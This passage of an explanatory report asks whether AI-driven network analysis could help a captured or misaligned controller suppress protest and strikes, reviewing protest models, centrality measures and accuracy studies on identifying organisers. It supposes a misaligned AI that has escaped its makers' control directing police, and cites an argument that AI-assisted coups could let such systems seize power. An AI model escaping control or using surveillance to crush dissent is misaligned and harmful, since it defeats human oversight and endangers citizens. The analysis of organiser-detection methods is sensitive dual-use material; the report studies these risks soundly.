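# Could AI-driven network analysis suppress the collective action that checks concentrated power?

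## How mass protest checks power, and where surveillance could interfere

Collective action, such as a protest, strike or boycott, is many people acting together for a shared end, though each has a reason to leave the risk to others. It can still check rulers who ignore the law after courts and elections have failed. Network analysis, the study of who has ties to whom, might weaken that check if AI systems can apply it to a whole population and the people in power act on the results.

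Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. Nurses, dockworkers and students begin to message one another about a general strike. Before they settle on a date, software searches the records of who contacted whom and identifies a few dozen people who seem central to the plan. The police arrest them overnight. The strike never happens, and most of the country never learns that anyone was planning it. The same could happen if an AI system that had escaped its makers' control, rather than a president, directed the police.

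### How collective action constrains a ruler

The standard account goes back to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent struggle. In Cebul's summary (*Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, 2025), every political system rests on working relationships that depend on people's routine acceptance, which they can withdraw. The groups a ruler relies on most, such as the security forces, business and religious organisations, are called pillars of support. Collective action puts pressure on them in three ways.

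Mass protest checks power partly through sheer numbers. A large crowd protects the people in it and shows everyone else, including the ruler's supporters, how widespread the discontent is. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that governments have almost always given way when a campaign brought out 3.5% of the population at its peak. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) notes that movements in Bahrain and Brunei reached that share and still lost, and that Chenoweth treats the figure as a rule of thumb. The pattern also doesn't prove that the crowd made the government give way, since people may turn out in such numbers mainly when a government already looks weak.

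Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In October 2000, Serbians from all over the country converged on Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, and police ignored an order to fire on them. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that when officers were later asked why they had not shot, they gave answers such as "I thought I saw my friend in the crowd". Crowd size also matters here, because a bigger and more varied crowd is more likely to include an officer's friend or relative.

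Finally, people can withhold their labour and cooperation. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the example of Sudan in 2019, where unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government of Omar al-Bashir before he fell. In Hong Kong in February 2020, hospital workers went on strike to demand that the border with mainland China be shut, and got the government to close all but three of its checkpoints. A strike or a stay-at-home doesn't need a crowd in a square, so the police have fewer people to film and arrest, but its planners still leave traces.

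### The record of campaigns since 1900

The best-known evidence that unarmed resistance works comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them sought to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation, or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

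In the same data, campaigns that met a violent crackdown were more than four times as likely to succeed when security forces defected on a large scale. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half won without them. Stephan and Chenoweth add that civil servants and other civilians sometimes switched sides when soldiers did not, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. They also caution that, because the data include each campaign only once, at its peak year, it is hard to tell whether defections brought victory or soldiers deserted a ruler who was already losing.

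Chenoweth later extended the count to 2019, including only successes within a year of a campaign's peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded outright. However, success rates changed sharply over the period.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% of the population |
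| 2010 to 2019 | under 34% | 1.3% of the population |

Violent campaigns did even worse in the 2010s, succeeding in 8% of cases. Datasets differ on when the decline of nonviolent campaigns began. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a corrected dataset for 1945 to 2013, dates it from 2001, while *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, dates it from around 2012. The page of the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, gives a much bleaker figure, reporting that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The page does not explain how the movements were counted, but the method must differ from the one behind the 34% figure.

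In 2020 Chenoweth thought better repression was only a minor cause of movements' declining success. Governments might have learned to anticipate and suppress movements, but Chenoweth found it more convincing that movements had become smaller, relied too much on street demonstrations and social media, and more often had violent fringes. By April 2025, in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) put more emphasis on repression, pointing out that armed and unarmed campaigns were failing together, which suggests that their opponents have become better at defeating both. Chenoweth lists AI surveillance among many tactics, including loyalty payments, purges and propaganda, but doesn't estimate how much it contributes. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) blame both regimes for modernising repression and movements for reducing a broad strategy to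 street protest.

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their dataset cannot include campaigns that a government crushes in their infancy, so it leans towards success. This is a serious weakness for studying early detection. The researchers circulated their list among experts to catch missing failures, but experts can only supply failures they have heard of. The president's arrests in the example above would not appear in the data. A government could become very good at stopping movements early while the success rate of the recorded ones stayed the same or even rose.

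The number of new campaigns, though only a rough check, is evidence against this. Chenoweth counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade, which was itself a record. Some of the increase may come from better news coverage. Still, whatever else digital surveillance did to movements in the 2010s, it did not stop them from forming in record numbers worldwide. The count ended before language models, AI systems that can read and summarise text, came into wide use.

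### Why people stay at home

A population can detest its ruler and still do nothing. If the ruler falls, everyone benefits, including those who stayed indoors, whereas the people who went out bear the risk of prison. This is the collective action problem. Write *B* for what a person would gain if the protest succeeded, *p* for the chance that this one person's presence decides the outcome, and *c* for the expected cost of going. Someone who weighs only personal gain and loss will go if

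*pB > c*.

In a crowd of 100,000, *p* might be one in 100,000, and the gain would then have to be 100,000 times what a protester stands to lose. People also act from anger, duty and loyalty to friends, and without those motives there would be no protests. But people are still tempted to wait, and Cebul reports the common view that the main obstacle for activists under an autocrat is the threat of repression and the collective action problem it creates.

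The cost *c* depends on the size of the crowd. If the police can make at most 500 arrests in a night, a protester's chance of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 1,000 and one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000. So people watch one another, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Organisers, the people who recruit, plan or coordinate for a movement, help many people join at once, so that they get past the dangerous early stage. Surveillance can remove some of the protection of a large crowd. If cameras and phone records let the police identify marchers afterwards, they can make more arrests in the days that follow.

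Governments use reactive repression against dissent that is already under way, for instance by dispersing a crowd. They use preventive repression before dissent appears in public, through surveillance, infiltration and early arrest. Preventive repression that singles out individuals is usually called pre-emptive targeting.

The timing of repression matters because repressing a protest already under way can provoke more resistance, an effect called backlash. Television pictures of police beating unarmed people may turn the public, and some of the police, against the government. A quiet arrest at home beforehand produces no such pictures, and no soldier has to decide whether to shoot at a crowd. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (Cebul and Pinckney, 2021), a study of China and Russia, sums up the challenge for movements as "increased legibility and decreased defection", meaning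 that the state can see its opponents more clearly and its own people desert it less. In 2025 Cebul went further, writing that governments are getting better at identifying dissidents in advance and that this cuts short the effects of mass protest on the security forces.

Technology also helps people organise, so the net effect is not obvious. Dragu and Lupu (2021) used a game-theoretic model of both effects in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* and concluded that new technology may on balance strengthen authoritarian control.

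### Points, ties and centrality

Network analysis represents people as points and their contacts as lines between them, called ties. In a network of five people, for example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all phone one another. Chloe also phones Dev, and Dev phones Ema.

A centrality score measures how important a person's position in such a network is. The simplest score counts ties. Chloe has three, Ana, Ben and Dev have two each, and Ema has one. Another score, betweenness, counts the pairs of other people whose shortest chain of calls runs through a given person. Ana scores zero, because nobody needs her to reach anyone else. Dev scores three, because Ema can reach Ana, Ben and Chloe only through him. Although Ana and Dev have the same number of ties, arresting Dev would cut Ema off, while arresting Ana would separate nobody. Ema, with one tie, belongs to the periphery, the many people in a real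 network who have few ties and low centrality.

The five lines don't show what the calls were about. Chloe may be planning a strike, or she may run the local bakery. The real organiser could be Ema, who is cautious and speaks only to Dev. A high score makes someone a candidate for attention, but only other evidence can settle whether that person is an organiser.

Movements can use the same methods. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth suggested that AI tools might help activists map the network around an autocrat and find the supporters most likely to waver. However, a state has an advantage because it can demand phone records, while a movement has to rely on whatever information it can find.

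### Captured and misaligned controllers

The controller is the person, small group or AI system that commands the state's force and surveillance. A captured controller is a government or AI system that a small group uses for its own ends, outside legal limits. A familiar example is a president who refuses to leave office. A misaligned controller is an AI system that holds power itself and pursues aims its makers did not intend.

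Nearly all the historical evidence concerns human rulers, who depend on other people to staff the police, run the ports and keep the electricity on. A human or AI ruler might escape some of that dependence by automating soldiers and police, in which case family ties between police and protesters would no longer matter.

One case can also lead to the other. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one participant argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

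### The five links

Surveillance can disable collective action as a check on power only if five things happen in sequence. The middle steps concern either known organisers or a nascent movement, meaning a group that has begun to recruit or plan but has not yet acted publicly on a large scale.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The controller obtains data on the contacts, movements or messages of the people who matter | Reports from recent protests; secret police archives |
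| Identification | Analysis picks out real organisers or real nascent movements, without too many false alarms | Accuracy tests on network data; forecasting trials; tests of language models |
| Action | The controller arrests, threatens or discredits them in time | Secret police archives; reports from recent protests |
| Failed mobilisation | The others do not act without them, and backlash does not bring out more people than the arrests removed | Formal models; studies of removing key people; statistical studies and experiments on surveillance |
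| No other check | Courts, legislators, defecting officials or foreign governments do not stop the controller | The record of past campaigns; analysis of captured and misaligned controllers |

A chain like this breaks easily. If each link held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. A ruler who could stop only that share of the movements against him would still have good reason to fear the rest.

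That sum understates the strength of the chain, partly because deterrence can work even where identification is poor. People who expect to be detected and punished may stay at home whether or not the software would find them. If they do, the controller needs neither accurate analysis nor many arrests.

The last link also depends on the one before it. Cebul notes that popular pressure emboldens hesitant elites to resist abuses of power, and gives the example of South Korea, where mass protests pushed parliament to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol after his aborted declaration of martial law in December 2024. If surveillance had kept the protesters at home, legislators would have had to stand up to Yoon without that public support.

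## What models of protest predict about watching and removing people

Whether an arrest stops a protest depends on what everyone else does next, which researchers have built formal models to predict. The models leave out most of what happens in a real country, but they help show which facts about a crowd decide the outcome and whether a ruler could know them.

### Thresholds and the missing person

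The sociologist Mark Granovetter presented the best-known threshold model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the next, until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

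The same arithmetic applies when police arrest someone before a protest. If they arrest the person with threshold *k*, the *k* people with lower thresholds still come, but the next person needs *k* + 1 people to be there already, so the protest stops at *k*. Arresting the person with threshold 0 prevents the protest, while arresting the person with threshold 99 only reduces it by one person.

A protest is much harder to stop if there are two people at each threshold. If the police arrest one of the two people with threshold 40, the other still joins, because eighty people with lower thresholds are already marching, and the protest grows to include all 199 people who remain free. If the police arrest both, everyone else still joins. Two arrests would stop this crowd only if they removed the two people willing to go first.

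In the final case, the police arrest nobody, but every threshold rises by one, as it might after a rumour of mass arrests. Nobody is now willing to go first, so all 200 people stay at home.

| Crowd | What the police do | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99 | Nothing | 100 |
| The same 100 | Arrest the person with threshold 40 | 40 |
| 200 people, two at each threshold | Arrest one person with threshold 40 | 199 |
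| The same 200 | Raise every threshold by one | 0 |

Spreading fear can therefore suppress protest more than removing individuals does, and the police can do it without knowing anything about particular people. To pick the right person to arrest, they would have to know people's thresholds, which network data does not contain. Phone records can show that Chloe has three contacts, but not whether she would march alone.

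Ties do affect the outcome, though. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd is rioting. So far, 48 people out of 100 are. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the share seems to this person to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations that added friendships of this kind to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one. To predict what a crowd would do, a ruler would need to know both the ties and the thresholds.

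Granovetter's example depends heavily on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally act against their thresholds, about 3% of the time on average. They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full turnout and the others failed. With occasional deviations, practically every group reached full turnout within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually filled the gap by chance. Groups of 1,000 reached it in ten rounds. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as with strict thresholds.

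Removing one person therefore matters most in a small group, such as the handful of people planning a strike, and much less once a thousand are involved. Randomness also overturns the result in the last row of the table. By Macy and Evtushenko's formula, a person in a crowd of 100 who wants one companion would go out alone about 45% of the time in each round, so a tiny rise in fear would not keep everyone at home. But turnout still fell as the average threshold rose, and it followed the general level of enthusiasm more closely than it did with strict thresholds. In a large crowd, a big rise in fear should still reduce turnout more than a few arrests would. Secret police archives offer some evidence on whether arrests actually spread fear or anger.

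### How the shape of the network changes the result

In Granovetter's basic model everyone can see the whole crowd. The political scientist David Siegel had people respond only to those they know. Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?* (2011), simulated populations of 1,000, in which each person has a private motivation *b* and feels a pull *c* from contacts. The pull starts at −1, when no contacts are taking part, and climbs towards 0 as more of them do. A person takes part when

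*b + c > 0*.

Someone with a motivation of 0.4 will therefore eventually join if more than 60% of their contacts are protesting. In each round, the repressor removes some of the protesters, either at random or starting with those with the most ties.

Siegel illustrates the effect of network shape with seven friends, one of them a rabble-rouser who will protest even if no one else does. If all seven know one another, the rabble-rouser's example may draw in two more before the police come, and those two can keep each other going. If the other six know only the rabble-rouser, arresting the rabble-rouser ends the protest. A random arrest would probably take one of the other six, and the rest would carry on.

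The large simulations had the same pattern. Where a few opinion leaders had most of the ties and differed in their views, even slow removal of the best-connected participants cut turnout sharply, while random removal did little. In networks without leaders, which Siegel uses to represent villages and cities, targeted and random removal had about the same effect. In one run with ten villages of 20 people each, the repressor removed 38, more than half of them from a single village, and participation never rose above 11%.

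Targeting failed where all the leaders strongly favoured the protest, because so many of them brought out followers that only very harsh repression could work. In rigid hierarchies with equally committed leaders, ties among followers raised turnout when there was no repression but made the movement more vulnerable to it, because followers who lost their links to the top were then influenced by other followers, who were less committed.

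Siegel concluded that in networks without leaders, knowing how dissatisfied people are is likely to help predict the effect of repression more than a detailed map of their ties would. When many people need little encouragement to protest, others replace those the repressor removes. This limits how much network analysis alone could help a ruler, even one with perfect phone records.

Siegel also made people in the model more willing to take part whenever the repressor removed someone they knew. In networks with opinion leaders, a little of this anger raised peak turnout threefold under slow removal and sixfold under fast removal, so removing people could produce a larger protest than doing nothing. In villages, anger had little overall effect unless enough people had ties to other villages.

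The simulated repressor removes only people who are already taking part, and it can identify them. This resembles police removing the first marchers more than police trying to find organisers before a protest starts. People also do not replace the ties they lose when someone is removed, although Siegel notes that preliminary simulations with an emerging underground gave broadly similar results.

### Opposition that people hide

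Dissatisfaction is hard to measure when it is dangerous to admit. The economist Timur Kuran put this problem at the centre of a theory of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the public preference they declare to others. Declaring a preference that differs from the private one is called preference falsification. In his theory, people weigh the rewards of siding with a camp, which grow with the camp's size, against the discomfort of lying. They ignore how their declaration might affect who rules the country, because one person's declaration can hardly change that.

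A government that most people hate can keep wide public support for years because people pretend to support it. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, a few people stop pretending. That makes the opposition look bigger still, so more people stop, and public support for the government can collapse within weeks. Afterwards everyone can see how much discontent there was, and the revolution looks inevitable.

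Kuran's three main cases are France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. At the start of 1917 Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder in the capital but "nothing serious". In a September 1977 study, CIA analysts judged the Shah of Iran very secure and the first demonstrations a minor matter for his police. The Soviet Union kept supporting him until the last few weeks of his rule. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down.

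Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that nobody had expected, so his cases can't show that revolutions usually come as a surprise. But in these cases, good access to information was not enough to predict the revolution. Software that reads private messages might reveal some of the preferences people hide in public, though people who know about it may be careful in their messages too. Khomeini's mistake also suggests that organisers may not know how the public will react, in which case a ruler couldn't find out even from a full record of their conversations.

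*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), by Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, models hiding one's views as a response to particular kinds of punishment. Each person in the model has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1 and a level of boldness, which is how much they value acting on that desire compared with avoiding punishment. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how severely it punishes anything above that, and how much it watches. The more dissenting an act is, the more likely the authority is to notice it.

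With uniform punishment, every offence carries the same penalty, so anyone who breaks the rules may as well act exactly as they wish. Everyone else keeps to what the authority tolerates. Suppose the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2, the penalty is 1, and a person has a boldness of 2. If the authority would notice even the mildest offence half the time, this person defies it when their desired dissent is above 0.6. If it would notice 90% of the time and the penalty stays the same, the cut-off rises to about 0.68. With a desired dissent of 0.65, this person would then drop from open defiance to the tolerated 0.2.

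With proportional punishment, the penalty grows with the offence. As long as surveillance is imperfect, the authority is also less likely to notice a small offence. People with moderate views may therefore speak freely, while the most discontented hold back part of what they want to say. Under uniform punishment, by contrast, the most discontented are the ones who speak out.

The authority in this model can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a penalty so severe that even the boldest person gives in. It then never has to punish anybody. Daymude and colleagues doubt that a real authority would know enough about its population to adopt this policy immediately, so they also simulated an authority that makes small random changes to its policy and keeps those that lower its costs. In an example run with 100,000 people, it came close to total suppression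 by round 5,000. They take a round to be days to weeks, so 5,000 rounds would last almost 14 years even at one day each.

When people in the model were bold enough on average and their average desired dissent was moderate, the authority almost never reached suppression, because punishing so many defiant people early on was too difficult. Daymude and colleagues conclude that resistance matters most at the start, before the majority has fallen silent and it has become easy to punish the rest harshly. However, people in the main model respond only to the authority and not to one another, so the model leaves out the thresholds and bandwagons that Granovetter and Kuran describe.

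### Repression before the protest

Organisers have new tools too. The game-theoretic model of Dragu and Lupu covers both sides at once. A government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. *S(r)* is the chance that the government stops the group before it can mobilise. *G(p)* is the chance that a group which survives this stage brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

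*[1 − S(r)] × G(p)*.

Effort is a burden for both sides, and better technology, written *t*, makes additional effort less burdensome for both. They choose their effort at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, but each knows how burdensome effort is for the other and can work out what to expect.

A government that expects more organising will repress more, because it is in greater danger, while a group that expects more repression will organise less, because its work is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore increases repression both directly, by making it easier, and indirectly, because the government prepares for a more capable opposition. It also makes organising easier but less likely to succeed, so the group's effort may rise or fall. Either way, the government becomes more likely to stop the group early.

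Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which *S(r) = r*, *G(p) = p*, and the two efforts cost *r²/2t* and *p²/2t*. A little more repression is worth *p* to the government and costs it *r/t*, so its best choice is *r = tp*. By the same reasoning the group's best choice is *p = t(1 − r)*. Solving the two equations together gives

*r = t²/(1 + t²)* and *p = t/(1 + t²)*,

and the chance that the government falls is *t/(1 + t²)²*. Putting in some values for *t* shows what happens as technology improves:

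| Technology *t* | Government stops the group early | Group wins if it survives | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Better technology helps the opposition until *t* reaches about 0.58, and helps the ruler after that. Because *t* has no unit, nobody can say which side of this turning point a real country is on. The turning point would also move if the model used other cost formulas.

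The result also depends on whom the technology helps. If it helps only the government, as facial recognition may, the government's chance of falling drops steadily. A new messaging app may help only the organisers. That leaves the government worse off, but it still responds with more preventive repression, and in the worked example its chance of falling eventually declines. Rulers do best if they can block the tools that help only organisers and allow the rest. Dragu and Lupu name China and Russia as states with well-developed means of controlling technology at home.

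This model treats the opposition as a single player, so it leaves out the problem of persuading frightened individuals to join. It also assumes that repression causes no backlash and that more repression always stops more groups. How well the police can tell an organiser from a baker with many customers affects *S(r)*, but the model doesn't represent it separately. If AI made surveillance cheap but inaccurate, repression could increase greatly while the chance of stopping a movement hardly changed.

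A ruler who can stop protests in advance also changes which protests take place. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) starts from two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011, after signs that the opposition was planning a march, the authorities deployed riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. The United States expressed concern about the first episode and imposed sanctions after the second.

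In their model, an opposition with a grievance can announce a protest publicly, plan it in secret, which has drawbacks, or do nothing. The ruler picks up clues and decides whether to block the protest, for example by closing squares or cutting off the internet. Blocking also harms the ruler, so he does it only when a protest seems likely enough. If blocking does him 2 units of harm and a protest would do him 10, he blocks whenever he thinks the chance of a protest is above 20%. Blocking always works in the basic version, so the only protests that take place are ones he thought at most 20% likely. When a ruler is more willing to block, the protests that still take place are less predictable.

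This explanation of surprise differs from Kuran's, in which protests surprise rulers because people hide their views. Here, rulers have already dealt with whatever they could foresee, so only the protests they misjudged are left. An outsider who tested forecasting software on such a country might find that it predicts protests poorly, even if the police were using the same software with great success.

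The model also implies that foreign governments make quiet prevention more attractive if they impose sanctions only when soldiers shoot at crowds.

To measure prevention, Andirin and colleagues used security alerts that the risk management firm Crisis24 wrote for business clients between 2010 and 2019. Clients use the alerts to plan travel, so analysts try to warn of protests beforehand. The alerts captured more than 89% of severe natural disasters, compared with 38% for the closest open database, though they missed many smaller protests. The main index counts each month in a country as one with strong prevention unless the alerts flagged a protest there in advance.

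The index closely tracked known periods of martial law and emergency rule. It often indicated prevention even in months with an unannounced protest, and it stayed high where repression continued after an emergency formally ended. It also rose when the prices of a country's export commodities rose, which gives governments more money. Violence and arrests at protests showed no similar pattern.

These checks support the index as a measure of prevention, but they are weaker evidence that prevention makes protest unpredictable, because the index is built on that assumption. A month may also pass without an announced protest because people had little to protest about. A direct test would need a separate record of what the police did to prevent protests, and few governments publish one.

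### What evidence could test

Most of these models make at least one prediction that could turn out to be wrong. They differ in how much they assume the ruler knows.

| Model | What the ruler knows | A prediction that evidence could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Macy and Evtushenko | There is no ruler in the model | Losing one person matters more in small groups than in large crowds |
| Siegel | Who is taking part, and how many ties each has | Targeted arrests work better than random ones where a few divided leaders have most of the ties, but not in networks without leaders |
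| Daymude and colleagues | Total dissent and the cost of punishing it, in the version that adapts | The most discontented speak out under uniform penalties and tone themselves down under proportional ones |
| Dragu and Lupu | The opposition's costs, but not its effort | Organised oppositions emerge less often as technology improves |
| Andirin and colleagues | Clues to secret plans, and the correct odds of a protest | Protests in highly preventive states come with little warning |

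Kuran's theory is harder to test in advance, since the preferences that matter come to light only once people stop hiding them.

The evidence so far is thin. Siegel applied the model to Iraq's January 2005 elections and expected Grand Ayatollah Ali Sistani's followers to hold up better under violence than Muqtada al-Sadr's, because Sistani's network had more unified leadership. The results fitted this expectation, but Siegel acknowledges that the data cannot rule out other explanations. Chenoweth counted a record number of new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, which does not fit well with Dragu and Lupu's prediction. But that prediction holds only if nothing else changes, and grievances may have grown at the same time.

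In these models, removing people requires the most knowledge of individuals, and deterring them requires far less. Siegel's repressor has to know who is taking part and who has the most ties. To stop Granovetter's crowd with one or two arrests, the police would have to know who was willing to go first. But the adaptive authority in Daymude and colleagues' model succeeds without identifying any leaders, as long as people believe that it will notice and punish dissent.

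That belief keeps people quiet partly because silence is safe. The authority in their model never punishes anyone who stays within the limits, and Siegel's repressor never removes a bystander. Andirin and colleagues do allow for false alarms, but a false alarm only closes a square unnecessarily and never imprisons an innocent person. If surveillance software flagged many people who had done nothing, silence would protect people less, and they would have less reason to stay quiet.

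## How accurately network data identifies organisers

The repressor in Siegel's simulation knew exactly how many ties each protester had. Police have records that miss some contacts and include many meaningless ones, and the number of ties a person has is only weak evidence that they are an organiser. The best tests of whether network data can identify leaders come from studies of organised crime, because long investigations sometimes produce separate evidence of who was in charge. Tests on protest movements are rarer and mostly use Twitter data.

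### Three scores that can disagree

Different centrality scores can pick out different people. Imagine a phone network of nine people. Farid phones Grace and three friends, and those friends phone nobody else. Grace also phones her sister and Hugo. Hugo also phones two cousins, who phone each other.

Farid has the highest degree, or number of ties, with four.

A person's betweenness is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest chain of calls runs through that person. If a pair has several equally short chains, each counts as a fraction. Grace has the highest betweenness. Without her, the network would split into three pieces, with four people on Farid's side, three on Hugo's, and her sister alone. Every chain between two pieces runs through Grace, so her score is 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 19.

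Eigenvector centrality gives people credit for having contacts who are themselves central:

*a person's score = the sum of their contacts' scores ÷ λ*

The constant λ is the same for everyone. Each score depends on the others, so a computer has to solve for all of them together. Only one value of λ (about 2.38 here) makes all nine scores positive. Hugo ranks first because his cousins raise each other's scores as well as his.

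| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 4 | 18 | 0.83 |
| Grace | 3 | 19 | 0.93 |
| Hugo | 3 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Each of Hugo's cousins | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Grace's sister | 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Each of Farid's friends | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

The mathematics can't show which score organisers tend to have, so researchers have to check the scores against people whose roles they already know.

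### Paul Revere's clubs

The most famous demonstration is *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, a satire by the sociologist Healy (2013), published in June 2013, soon after news broke of the American surveillance programme PRISM. Its narrator is a junior analyst working for the British Crown in 1772. He has no letters or conversations, only a table showing which of 254 men belonged to which of seven organisations in and around Boston.

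Multiplying this table by a flipped copy of itself shows how many organisations any two men had in common. Healy treated each shared membership as a tie and calculated centrality scores. Paul Revere, who later rode to warn the colonists that British troops were coming, had the highest betweenness at 3,839, followed by Thomas Urann at 2,185 and Joseph Warren at 1,817. Revere linked groups that otherwise had few members in common.

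Membership lists can therefore reveal a great deal about a person without any record of what anyone said, but the result depends on which centrality score is used. Revere ranked just behind three other men in eigenvector centrality, and neither Urann nor Warren made the top ten on that score, although Warren sent Revere on his ride. Samuel Adams, one of the chief organisers of Boston's resistance, belonged to four of the seven groups but appears in none of the top-ten lists that Healy printed.

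Healy also knew the answer in advance. His data came from an appendix to historian David Hackett Fischer's book about Revere, and Fischer had already picked out the organisations that mattered. If success had meant finding Adams, the same calculation would have failed. Healy's analyst admits the method might produce misleading patterns, but expects "more and better metadata" to solve most of the problem.

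### Tests on known leaders

Calderoni (2015), in *Predicting Organized Crime Leaders*, ran a fairer test using data from Operation Infinito, an investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, in the Milan area. Court documents recorded who attended which meetings. They also showed who held which office, because police had recorded suspects discussing the hierarchy. Calderoni could therefore compare centrality with leadership without using the same evidence for both.

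The sample covered 129 meetings and 215 people, 33 of them leaders. A statistical model used betweenness and the number of times each person had met others to estimate who was a leader. It classified 92.6% of people correctly, but labelling everyone a non-leader would have been correct for about 85%.

Recall and precision are more useful measures here. Recall is the share of true cases that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The model found 22 of the 33 leaders, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flagged about five of the other 182 people, so its precision was about 81%. With only the first 34 meetings, it found 12 of the 27 leaders who had appeared by then. That is useful to police early in an investigation, though they would have missed more than half of those leaders.

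A later study, *The Nature of Organized Crime Leadership* (Calderoni and Superchi, 2019), compared data on meetings with data on tapped phone calls from Infinito and three other 'Ndrangheta investigations. Of the 70 leaders, 16 never appeared in the phone data. The table shows how many leaders the best model for each kind of data found.

| Investigation | Leaders | Found from meetings | Found from phone calls |
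|---|---|---|---|
| Aemilia | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Crimine | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Infinito | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| Minotauro | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 25 | 8 |

Even these low figures overstate how well police could identify leaders. The best models based on meetings also used whether prosecutors had charged a person with mafia membership, which police would not know at the start. Betweenness alone identified 18 leaders from the meetings data. Both studies also tested their models on the same people used to fit them, and models usually do worse on new cases.

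On average, leaders' betweenness in the meeting data was almost 18 times that of other people. Even so, leaders were not easy to identify from their scores, because many had ordinary scores and some non-leaders had high ones.

Calderoni and Superchi think meetings reveal more about leaders than phone calls do, because a boss can leave calls to others but can't easily skip a wedding, a funeral or a summit. Leaders may be less visible in a business that needs less ceremony. Calderoni's study of mafia drug trafficking found that the highest-ranking people were not the most central in the network and controlled the smuggling through family and ritual ties.

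The people who are central to a network can also change over time. *The Game is the Game* (2025) follows a criminal group through a two-year investigation, using a score that accounts for when contacts happened. It separates people who stayed central throughout from those who made key contributions for a limited period, a distinction that a single map of all the contacts would obscure. A protest movement may also have organisers who are important for only a few weeks.

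Protest organisers could be easier or harder to find than mafia bosses. Many protesters take fewer precautions than professional criminals, but a new movement may lack the formal offices and ceremonies that bring the 'Ndrangheta's leaders together. Prosecutors had also spent years working out which people and meetings belonged in the 'Ndrangheta file, and police looking for a new movement don't start with such a file.

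### Finding movement organisations on Twitter

In *Beyond the Eye-Catchers*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) studied actual movements, though they looked for organisations rather than individual organisers. They collected tweets from February 2014 to May 2015 with hashtags linked to Black Lives Matter (4.3 million accounts) or women's rights (2.4 million accounts). Paid online workers sorted a sample of more than 2,000 accounts into movement organisations, other organisations and individuals. On accounts whose type the researchers already knew, the workers were right 82% of the time.

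Bozarth and Budak used these labels to train software to separate organisations from individuals, and then movement organisations from businesses, public bodies and other groups. They measured its performance by AUC, which for the second step is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen movement organisation a higher score than a randomly chosen organisation of another kind. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

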